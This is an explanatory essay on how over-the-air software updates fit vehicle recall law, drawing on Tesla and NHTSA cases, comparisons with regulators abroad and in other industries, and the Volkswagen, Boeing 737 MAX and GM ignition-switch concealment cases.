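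Critics called the September update a "shadow recall", according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s After-the-Fact ‘Recall’ of Software Update Upends Old Rules of the Road*. Tesla handled its next problem differently. On 23 October it released a new test version of Full Self-Driving, its more ambitious driver-assistance software, and the next morning owners began reporting that their cars were braking without warning. Tesla withdrew the version, disabled the faulty functions in cars that already had it, and sent out a fix on 25 October. On 29 October, the fifth working day after the first reports, it announced a recall of about 11,700 cars. David Friedman, a former head of NHTSA, said Tesla seemed to be "actually starting to follow the law".

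As the Autopilot investigation continued, NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analysed 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the driver would have been able to see the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. The agency also stated that a driver's misuse of a system does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly when the misuse is foreseeable, which weakened any defence based on the driver's responsibility.

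NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 reported crashes. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the figures behind the finding that drivers were not paying attention. NHTSA had good timing data for 109 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path, and in 59 of them an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact.

After a series of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla decided on a recall on 5 December 2023 and filed it on 12 December, again five working days later. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that the company acted "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The recall was much larger than the one NHTSA had asked about, and it concerned the controls against misuse of Autopilot, not the detection of emergency lights. NHTSA then closed its investigation. Neither Tesla's report nor NHTSA's account of its findings settles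 whether Tesla should have filed a recall in September 2021.

In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA asked about two more Tesla updates, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. Both related to problems that NHTSA had raised with Tesla before the recall, but Tesla had not included either update in the recall. NHTSA again asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, why not.

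The agency also planned to examine Tesla's change to the sensitivity of one of the recall's new attention checks. Unlike a new brake rotor, a software remedy can be weakened by a later update, so it would be sensible to require companies to report changes to a remedy as well as the remedy itself.

### The case against the word "recall"

The Conversation notes that Elon Musk has objected for years to calling wireless updates recalls. Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla shareholder, launched a petition asking NHTSA to stop using the word for them and to stop requiring paper letters. The main complaints are that nobody has to return the car, that the letter often arrives long after the fix (about two months later in the case of the small lettering), and that the word makes trivial faults look serious. A headline about 2.2 million recalled cars sounds alarming even when the remedy is a larger font.

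NHTSA told Teslarati that owners need to know about a wireless remedy in case it fails to download or does not work. That is a good reason to notify owners, but not necessarily to use the word "recall" or send the notice by mail.

Smith replies to the critics that updates and recalls overlap. In his view, a manufacturer is conducting a recall when it changes its software to fix a safety problem. He first distinguished physical recalls from virtual ones, which need no visit to a dealer, in 2012. He also concedes part of the critics' case, calling the requirement to post letters about completed fixes perhaps "a tad anachronistic".

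The statute mostly supports him. It refers to notification and remedy, and it lets the manufacturer repair the car, replace it or refund the price. One phrase favours the critics. The manufacturer must provide the remedy when the car "is presented for remedy", which implies that somebody brings it in.

Merritt's proposal would be harmful if it removed the legal duties along with the word "recall". Suppose a company could remedy a dangerous battery by replacing it or by limiting its charge with a software update, and only the replacement counted as a recall. By choosing the update, the company would avoid paying for a new battery, reporting to NHTSA and filing progress reports for five years. It would then have a legal incentive to choose software even when replacing the battery was better.

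Smith's labels would keep the duties, but they would not distinguish trivial faults from serious ones, because a virtual recall could concern lettering or brakes. That would require a second label for severity, like the one the FDA uses for medical device recalls. In a Class I recall, the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, while in a Class III recall it is unlikely to harm anyone. Under a similar system, the lettering recall would have been a virtual recall of the lowest class.

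### Letters that arrive after the fix

Tesla's camera recall illustrates the delay. Tesla began sending out the correction on 11 April 2026, and almost all the cars had it before the company filed its report. NHTSA expected the letters to go out on 3 July, 83 days after the rollout began and 60 days after the report.

The letters are still of some use, because a driver who backed into something in April might learn that the blank screen was partly to blame. But drivers most needed a warning on 10 April, when they could have waited for the picture before reversing. A message on the car's screen could have reached them in time, unlike a letter.

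In 2015 Congress gave NHTSA 270 days to write a rule adding electronic notices to the paper ones. The agency proposed a rule in September 2016 and a revised version in January 2025. Under the revised version, manufacturers would have to make all reasonable efforts to contact each owner individually by electronic means. They would use broader methods, such as social media or radio, for owners they could not reach that way. Manufacturers could use messages on the car's screen. Toyota had objected that drivers would not scroll through the full legal text on a screen, so NHTSA allowed shorter messages.

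Every recall would still require paper letters, but the envelope would read "URGENT SAFETY RECALL" instead of "SAFETY RECALL NOTICE". The new wording might persuade more owners to have faulty airbags replaced. It would also strengthen the complaint about trivial recalls, since owners would receive the same envelope about lettering that an update had corrected weeks before.

Section 107 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), dated 19 May, would instead let owners ask to receive recall notices only electronically. The manufacturer would have to comply free of charge and let owners reverse their choice. This would reduce pointless letters, but only for owners who made the request. The section does not shorten the 60-day deadline, so a manufacturer could still send the email months after the update.

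### Medical devices, aircraft and cars elsewhere

Other regulators do not all rely on the manufacturer's judgement that a product was dangerous.

| Products | What creates the duty | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, United States | Unreasonable risk, or breach of a standard | Report within five working days of learning of it |
| Medical devices, United States | A correction made to reduce a risk to health | Report within ten working days of starting it |
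| Aircraft, United States | A change to the approved design | Obtain approval first |
| Cars, UN Regulation 156 | A change that affects the car's approval | Obtain approval first |
| Cars, China | A wireless update | File it first |

The FDA's rules on corrections and removals, in Part 806 of its regulations, are the closest to the American rules for cars. A correction includes a repair or modification made where the device is used, so a wireless update can qualify. Improvements that do not reduce a risk to health are exempt. A company that decides it need not report a correction must keep a record of its reasons, which an inspector can read. Raviv recommends that carmakers voluntarily keep similar records.

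Aircraft manufacturers need the regulator's approval to change software, because the software is part of the design the regulator approved. They can get minor changes approved by a simpler procedure. When the Federal Aviation Administration finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same type, it issues an airworthiness directive. Nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft without complying with the directive, whereas a car owner may ignore a recall.

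UN Regulation 156 applies in the European Union, Japan and several other places, but not in the United States. Where it applies, authorities approve a car's steering, brakes and other systems before the car goes on sale. The manufacturer can give the software relevant to each approval an identification number, called an RXSWIN. The number for steering, which Regulation 79 covers, is the R79SWIN. Before releasing an update that would affect an approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. If the approval changes, the manufacturer changes the number. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the approved version. The manufacturer must also record the purpose of each update and tell the owner about the update before installing it wirelessly.

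China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on connected cars in February 2025. It requires manufacturers to file wireless updates with the ministry and to get approval before using them to add automated driving functions. An update that corrects a defect is also a recall, which the market regulator supervises. Hiding a defect, by an update or any other means, is an offence under China's 2012 recall regulation. The fine is 1 to 10 per cent of the value of the defective cars, which would be $20 million to $200 million for 100,000 cars worth $20,000 each.

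Under the American rules for cars and medical devices, whether a company must report a software change depends on why it made the change, and outsiders often cannot find that out. The rules for aircraft and UN Regulation 156 depend mainly on what changed, which an inspector can check. A manufacturer might still describe a safety fix as an improvement, but the authority would at least know that the software had changed. This approach creates more paperwork for harmless changes and may delay urgent ones. Regulation 156 could also miss an update that removes a serious hazard without affecting anything the authority had approved.

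### Four borderline updates

Four invented examples show how the American test works in practice.

*Larger warning icons.* If an update enlarges the lettering on a brake warning from 4 to 5 millimetres, the old lettering was legal, because the federal standard requires only 3.2 millimetres. Meeting that minimum does not prove that a display is safe, since larger alerts were part of the remedy in Tesla's Autopilot recall, according to NHTSA. The best argument for a recall would be that drivers were missing the warning, and without evidence of that, the manufacturer could reasonably call the change an improvement. An increase from 3 to 4 millimetres would be a recall even if every driver could read the old lettering, because it was below the legal minimum.

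An update might make a car start braking for pedestrians 0.3 seconds sooner. At 30 miles an hour, the car covers about 4 metres in that time, so a car that would have hit a pedestrian at about 18 miles an hour could stop just short. That alone does not make the old software defective, because almost any better braking system would have prevented some past accidents. If every such improvement counted as an admission of a defect, companies would have a reason not to make them.

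The best argument for a recall would be that the old software failed at something it was supposed to do, for example by recognising pedestrians late when they wore dark clothes. A comparison with similar cars would help. NHTSA made one in the Autopilot investigation and found that Tesla was an outlier. The company should file a recall if a fault made the old version much worse than its rivals, but if that version performed as designed and about as well as they did, the update is an improvement.

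An update that limits battery charging to 90 per cent should be a recall if engineers proposed it because they feared fires, even if the fires would happen only in parked cars and nobody yet knew the cause. The manufacturer might argue that the limit is just a precaution to make batteries last longer, but few companies would take away range that owners had paid for without a strong reason. If the engineers' records showed that they had discussed only battery life, the company would not owe a recall, though it might well owe its customers compensation. Even in a recall, the limit might not be enough as a permanent remedy. Under the U.S. Code, a repair is not adequate if it substantially impairs the operation of the car, and an owner who could no longer drive to work and back would have a good case that it did.

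*A fault never seen on the road.* An engineer reading the code finds that an unusual sequence of events would switch off the power steering. Nobody has been hurt or has complained, and the sequence may never happen, but the company should file a recall because NHTSA does not wait for a car to fail when the cause of a hazard is known. Even a rare fault can occur many times in a large fleet. Suppose the sequence has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening on any trip. Even 100,000 test drives would have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, but a million cars making 1,000 trips a year each would lose their power steering about 100 times a year in total.

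The answer would be different if the fault were a flickering clock, or if the sequence could happen only in a laboratory. In doubtful cases, Raviv suggests that manufacturers consider treating the update as a recall, because regulators may later disagree with a decision not to recall. This is sensible advice for a single company, but if every company followed it, owners would receive more letters about trivial faults and might pay less attention to serious ones.

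## How updates have been used to hide defects, and how to tell

In 2014 Volkswagen recalled diesel cars in the United States to update their software. It told owners and regulators that the update would improve the cars, but the update also made the emissions-cheating code better at detecting when a car was being tested. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Few incomplete update records involve deception this serious. A release note that mentions only "improvements" may cover a dangerous fault, a trivial one or none at all, and readers can't tell which from the note alone.

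### Degrees of concealment

A bad record proves concealment only if someone at the company knew enough about the defect to hide it. The table lists four ways a record can go wrong, from least to most serious.

| What the company did | What somebody there must have known | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Published vague release notes | That the software had changed | Habit, or a writer without the details |
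| Called a safety fix an improvement | That the old version could hurt people | An honest belief that the old risk was reasonable |
| Hid a symptom | That the cause was still there | The warning was a false alarm |
| Gave a regulator a false account | The truth, and that the account differed from it | A genuine mistake about the cause |

Vague release notes are very weak evidence of concealment. If a company describes all 50 of its updates in a year as "improvements and bug fixes", the phrase doesn't help identify the two that corrected the brakes. Vagueness would be more suspicious if the company normally wrote detailed notes and was vague only about the brakes.

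A misleading label can also come from several people who each know only part of the facts. Suppose an engineer finds that a brake controller occasionally fails to respond to the pedal for half a second, corrects the fault and records it in a database. Another employee, who has to summarise 40 changes for owners, sees an entry about brake timing and writes "smoother braking". Neither has lied, but if a manager had read the engineer's entry and asked for milder wording, that would be concealment. Owners would read the same words in both cases, so only the company's internal messages could show which had happened.

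Hiding a symptom is harder to excuse, though that depends on what the engineers had found. Suppose an update raises the temperature at which a battery warning comes on from 60 to 70 degrees. If tests had shown that the cells were safe up to 80 degrees, the update just prevents unnecessary warnings. But if the engineers knew that cells could catch fire at 65, a fire could now start before the warning comes on. A company that never ran the test is careless, or worse if it skipped the test because it feared the result.

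A 2013 Chrysler recall is hard to classify as concealment or an honest repair. Safety Research & Strategies' *Software Promises and Perils* describes how cracks in a circuit board could shift some Jeeps into neutral. Chrysler installed new software and left the board in the car. About a year later, the company told dealers to reprogram the same module again, even in cars that had already had the recall work. In May 2015 it reprogrammed the module once more under a "Customer Satisfaction" campaign. The consultancy suspects that software could not make up for a cracked board. That may be right, but the later versions could also have corrected a minor annoyance in the first. The "Customer Satisfaction" label is a poor record of why Chrysler's engineers changed the software again, and without knowing the reason, nobody can fairly call it concealment.

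False statements to a regulator are the most serious, but they are not always lies. The maker of the Therac-25 greatly overstated how much safer its changes had made the machine, but it also admitted that it was not sure what had caused the accident.

American carmakers must also report defects that they should have known about, so a company can break the recall law without concealing anything. A regulator that wants a recall therefore seldom needs to prove what anyone knew, but a prosecutor does.

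### Volkswagen

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. Supervisors realised that it could not meet new limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) and still attract enough buyers, according to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which Volkswagen accepted as part of its guilty plea. So they had software written to cheat emissions tests. When engineers objected that autumn, a more senior supervisor told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught.

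Regulators use the term "defeat device" for software that weakens a car's emission controls in conditions drivers can expect in normal use. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed Volkswagen's device from the program in the engine's control unit. Inspectors test a car on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. One American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. For each test it was designed to recognize, the program stored the minimum and maximum distance a car could have covered at each moment. It started in a test mode that kept emissions low. Once the car's distance had fallen outside the limits for every stored test, the program switched to a road mode in which NOx emissions could reach 35 times the legal limit.

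With this design, a car might run cleanly on the road for longer than necessary, but it would not pollute during a test. Around 2012, exhaust parts began failing in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more strain on the exhaust system than it was built for. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that the soot filter could last only 50,000 miles at normal load, when it was required to last 120,000.

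In July 2012 the engineers explained the problem to two supervisors, using a document that illustrated how the cheating worked. Both told them to destroy the document. In April 2013 one of the two approved a refinement that made updated cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they detected a test. To help detect tests, the program now checked the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. In the researchers' reconstruction, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second counted as evidence that the car was on the road.

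Volkswagen also installed this software in cars it had already sold. It did so in 2014 through voluntary recalls and during routine maintenance, without revealing the purpose, according to the Ninth Circuit's *In re Volkswagen "Clean Diesel" Marketing, Sales Practices, and Products Liability Litigation* (2020). Volkswagen claimed the update would deal with "durability and emissions issues", in the words of the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

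The story was partly true. The exhaust parts were failing, and the update was meant to reduce the strain on them. It may also have reduced pollution. Two counties sued Volkswagen for tampering with cars after their sale, and in June 2023 a federal judge dismissed the claims. Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Obtains Summary Judgment for Volkswagen in Emissions Litigation Brought by Counties* says he found "overwhelming" evidence that the updates had lowered NOx emissions. The firm represented Volkswagen, but the Daily Journal's *Volkswagen wins summary judgment on updates to 'defeat devices'* (2023) also reported that the judge found a reduction. An engineering consultancy hired by Volkswagen had done the testing.

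California's regulator tested cars after Volkswagen's 2014 recall and found "only a limited benefit", according to Gibbs Law Group's *Volkswagen Diesel Emissions Lawsuit*. If a car emitted 35 times the limit, an update that cut emissions by 30 per cent would still leave them at 24.5 times the limit. An update can do some of what the manufacturer promised and still help to hide a defect, so evidence that an update worked does not show that the manufacturer was honest about it.

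Volkswagen's case concerns health rather than crashes. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, published by the California Air Resources Board (CARB) in 2015, said that the violations "do not present a safety hazard" and that owners could keep driving. But nitrogen oxides (NOx) help form ozone and fine particles, which CARB associates with premature deaths and hospital admissions. Most of the people put at risk by breathing this air had never bought a Volkswagen.

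In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between emissions in tests and on the road. They had driven three cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and two emitted up to about 40 times the permitted NOx. For more than a year, Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations and offered software and hardware "fixes" without mentioning the defeat device. The regulators then threatened not to approve its 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently during tests. While the company prepared a formal admission, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which Volkswagen later recovered.

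On 2 November 2015 Volkswagen made another false statement, denying that its 3-litre engines had any forbidden software. Seventeen days later Audi, which had developed those engines, admitted that their software had three undisclosed functions, one of which was a defeat device. By then regulators no longer took descriptions of software on trust. In January 2016 California rejected a plan to repair the 2-litre cars because it gave too little information for a technical evaluation, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. Volkswagen was convicted of three felonies and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

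General Motors had used a cruder device in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. To stop the engines stalling, the control unit enriched the fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. This fixed a fault that drivers would have wanted fixed, but the official test missed the extra emissions because it was run with the air conditioning off. Contag and colleagues report that GM paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

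### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made its software change before the 737 MAX entered service. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres its nose tended to rise too easily. Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first intended MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far.

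Using software to offset how an aircraft handles is not dishonest. But in a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS's wider authority. They deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need for a new model. The two learned of the wider authority in November 2016 and did not correct what the group believed about MCAS. The group left MCAS out of its report on training, so American airlines left it out of their manuals and courses.

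A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. More training might not have saved either aircraft, since the program's dependence on one sensor was a serious design fault. But the Lion Air pilots had to deal with a system that their manuals did not explain.

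Other Boeing employees had disclosed the change to the FAA officials who judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly, so one part of the agency had information that another part needed. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him. A company can admit to deceiving a regulator without a court finding any individual guilty of it, because the relevant knowledge is spread across many employees.

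The same aircraft had a smaller fault, of a kind that software updates routinely correct. In 2017 Boeing's engineers discovered that a warning about disagreement between the two nose-angle sensors worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge. Boeing decided that the fault did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later routine update of the cockpit displays. In May 2019 it acknowledged that it had not told airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA considered the fault low risk, but said that earlier notice would have helped to avoid confusion. Boeing's engineers may have sincerely believed that the risk was low, in which case the company was slow to disclose the fault but was not concealing it. The case also shows how a planned update can delay disclosure, because a company that has already scheduled a correction can easily persuade itself that there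 is nothing to announce.

### The General Motors ignition switch

Manufacturers can also alter hardware silently. General Motors fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump could turn it out of "run" while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and power steering, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

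In April 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a version with a longer plunger and spring, which was harder to turn by accident, but he did not change the part number. This went against normal practice, according to the internal investigation that GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas (2014), and it misled GM's staff for years. They could see that airbags were failing in older cars but not newer ones, but their records indicated that all the cars had the same switch.

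An engineer working for the family of a woman who died in a Cobalt in 2010 uncovered the change. The family had sued GM, and the engineer bought a new switch and compared it with the one from her car. The switches had the same part number but different internal parts. In October 2013, GM obtained documents from its supplier that confirmed the change. It began a recall in February 2014 that grew to about 2.6 million cars. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

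In 2015 GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA from about the spring of 2012, and paid $900 million to settle the criminal case. The admission does not cover the 2006 change to the switch. The engineer later said that he did not remember approving that change, and no court has decided why he kept the old part number, which may have been carelessness. But GM's silence after the spring of 2012 was concealment, because by then people at the company knew that a defective switch could disable the airbags.

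### What remains after the change

The old switches survived in scrapyards, in unrepaired cars and in the wreck at the centre of the lawsuit, and an engineer could take one apart without GM's permission. But when an update overwrites a program, the old version disappears from the car. If a car updates itself after a crash, an expert who then examines it will find a program that was not running during the crash.

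Copies of the program may survive elsewhere, and in one respect they are better evidence than an old switch, because they don't wear. Anyone comparing two metal switches has to work out which differences come from use, a step that isn't needed when comparing two copies of a program.

Contag and colleagues got old versions of the software from Volkswagen's internet portal, where repair shops could download official files named by part number and revision, and from enthusiasts who modify engines. The enthusiasts had also collected confidential documents from Bosch, which made the control units and wrote their code. The researchers built a tool to search 926 versions and found 406 potential defeat devices covering eight years. They are described as potential because the tool identified the detection code and checked its effect on only one engine subsystem. The researchers could not be completely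 sure that the documents from enthusiasts' websites were authentic, but the documents matched the code wherever they checked.

The archive let the researchers follow the device as it grew from no stored driving profiles to seven, and later to ten, three of which included the steering check. They date the larger set to software from 2009 onwards, but Volkswagen admitted that a supervisor approved the steering check in April 2013. One likely explanation is that the function was in the code for years before anybody switched it on. An old version can therefore show what a program could do, but it may not show when the company decided to use that function.

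Researchers could obtain Volkswagen's software because garages needed copies of it. A manufacturer that sends encrypted updates directly to its cars does not need to give anyone else a copy. The move from workshop to wireless updates may therefore remove the evidence that made this research possible, unless manufacturers are required to keep it.

### When secrecy protects users

The best argument for patching silently is computer security. If a company announces that a certain message can unlock its cars, thieves will try it on cars that have not yet been patched. In 2015 BMW sent a wireless patch to 2.2 million cars after ADAC, the German motoring club, found a way to unlock them through their data connection.

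The protection a silent patch offers depends on how fast attackers work. They can compare the program before and after any patch, even a silent one, and use the difference to help find the flaw. Suppose half of the devices still unprotected install a silent patch every ten days. If the company announces the flaw, owners hurry and half install the patch every three days, but attackers need only five days to build an attack.

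| Company's choice | Attack ready after | Devices still unprotected by then |
|---|---|---|
| Silent patch, slow attackers | 30 days | 12.5% |
| Silent patch, quick attackers | 7 days | 62% |
| Announced patch | 5 days | 31% |

With these invented figures, staying silent protects more devices only if attackers need more than about 17 days to work out what the patch changed. Silence is more attractive when devices update themselves, because an announcement then does little to speed up installation. Hospital pumps and other devices updated by hand give less reason for silence, since the hospital needs a reason to take a pump out of use.

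The case for keeping a flaw secret ends once most devices have the patch. By then, the remaining owners are the ones who most need to know, and attackers have had plenty of time to find the flaw by comparing versions, so silence mainly protects the company's reputation. CERT's practice of publishing after 45 days sets one sensible limit. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will set another by requiring manufacturers to publish information about a flaw once they have released a fix, though they may wait, where they can justify it, until users have had a chance to install it. A company that delays telling the public can still report the flaw confidentially to the authorities on the first day.

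None of this helps a company whose brakes fail in cold weather, since no attacker is involved and a warning lets drivers take care.

Some faults are both safety defects and security vulnerabilities. For example, a corrupt radio message might shut down a car's steering, and an attacker might learn to send one on purpose. The manufacturer could then tell drivers what the failure feels like and what to do about it, but keep the content of the message secret until the cars have been updated.

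### Six checks for an outsider

A journalist, researcher or owner who suspects that an update hid a defect can ask six questions. The answer to any of them may be reassuring but wrong.

| Question | What the answer can miss | Who can get the record |
|---|---|---|
| Was the fault known, and when? | Knowledge that nobody wrote down, or that somebody deleted | Prosecutors, regulators and, through the courts, people who sue |
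| Was a report due? | A false report | Anyone can search published recalls, but only regulators and courts can demand the reasons for not filing |
| Is the old version kept? | Who switched a function on, and why | The manufacturer, and anyone who saved a copy |
| Can the installed version be identified? | What that version does | Inspectors, workshops and owners with the right equipment |
| Did anyone measure failures before and after? | Conditions that nobody measured | The manufacturer, and regulators that ask |
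| Did anyone independent test it? | The cause of a bad result, and whether it was deliberate | Anyone with a car, instruments and money |

Volkswagen is a good case for testing the questions in the table because the truth eventually came out. In March 2014 an outsider could have answered very little, and the most useful answer came from the last question.

*Independent testing.* The West Virginia researchers found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by testing the cars on the road. Even an independent laboratory would have found the cars clean if it had repeated the official procedure. The road tests could not explain the discrepancy, though, and Volkswagen gave false explanations for more than a year. Its 2017 settlement requires it to test cars with the same kind of portable equipment the researchers used.

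*Failures before and after.* California tested cars after the recall and found little improvement, which gave it a reason to reject the company's account. The official test would not have exposed the problem, because the cars would have passed it both before and after the update. NHTSA's query about Waymo and school buses depends on a similar before-and-after comparison, but the public does not have the figures for it.

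*The installed version.* Volkswagen's files had part numbers and revisions but did not name the models that used them, so Contag and colleagues matched them to cars through parts dealers' websites. Part numbers can also mislead, because a company can change a part without changing its number, as GM did with its ignition switch. A better identifier is a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the file. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different code, and for a 256-bit hash the chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The inspector still has to calculate the hash from the unit's memory, because the installed program could be written to display a different program's hash.

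Enough old versions survived for researchers to trace the device through eight years of software. They still had to recognise it in documents that call the test-detection signal an "acoustic condition", which sounds like a way to make the engine quieter. A regulator could guard against the loss of old versions by requiring manufacturers to deposit each release with a third party and publish its hash. This would preserve the evidence without revealing the code.

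Volkswagen would have appeared to meet its duty to report, since it had announced recalls. It breached that duty by leaving information out of its applications for approval, which had to describe and justify every device that could alter the emission controls. An outsider who checks only whether a company filed something can detect a missing report, but not a dishonest one.

The meetings of 2012 and 2013, which show what Volkswagen knew, are now public because prosecutors obtained the records and the company admitted the facts. Nobody outside the company could have established those facts in 2014. Deletion nearly destroyed some of the evidence, but the attempt was itself a crime and helped to prove intent. The public still cannot tell what Tesla knew when it released its emergency-light update in 2021, because the company's explanation is confidential.

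### Who can demand the records

Owners and researchers can examine software but cannot make a company hand anything over. Examining it was legally risky in the United States until 2015, when the Copyright Office granted exemptions that let owners bypass the digital locks on their cars' software for repairs and let researchers do so for good-faith security work. GM and the tractor maker John Deere had opposed the exemptions, according to Safety Research & Strategies. The owners' exemption at first excluded the telematics unit, which receives wireless updates.

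People who sue can ask a judge to order disclosure, which is how GM's switch came to light. But judges also limit what plaintiffs can see. Law360's *In re* news listing on the Volkswagen litigation records that in July 2022 a judge narrowed the two counties' access to information about the updates, five years after Volkswagen pleaded guilty. The counties were suing under rules against tampering with a car's emission controls. The Ninth Circuit observed that Congress apparently never imagined a manufacturer tampering with its own cars after selling them. Customers who have agreed to private arbitration usually lose the right to demand documents altogether.

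Regulators have more power, but their powers differ. California and the EPA could stop Volkswagen from selling its next models by refusing to approve them. NHTSA cannot do this, because American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet the safety standards. It can demand records and fine a company that withholds them, but it first has to know what to ask about.

Proposed American rules for driverless cars may leave NHTSA with less evidence. Brooks (2026), who runs the Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee in January that a draft bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that their cars are safe, but not to submit it. He compared it to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". According to Brooks, a campaigner who opposed much of the bill, NHTSA could obtain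 the document only in a crash investigation or if the transportation secretary formally demanded it. If an update quietly removed a hazard before anyone crashed, neither NHTSA nor the secretary would have an obvious reason to ask for it.
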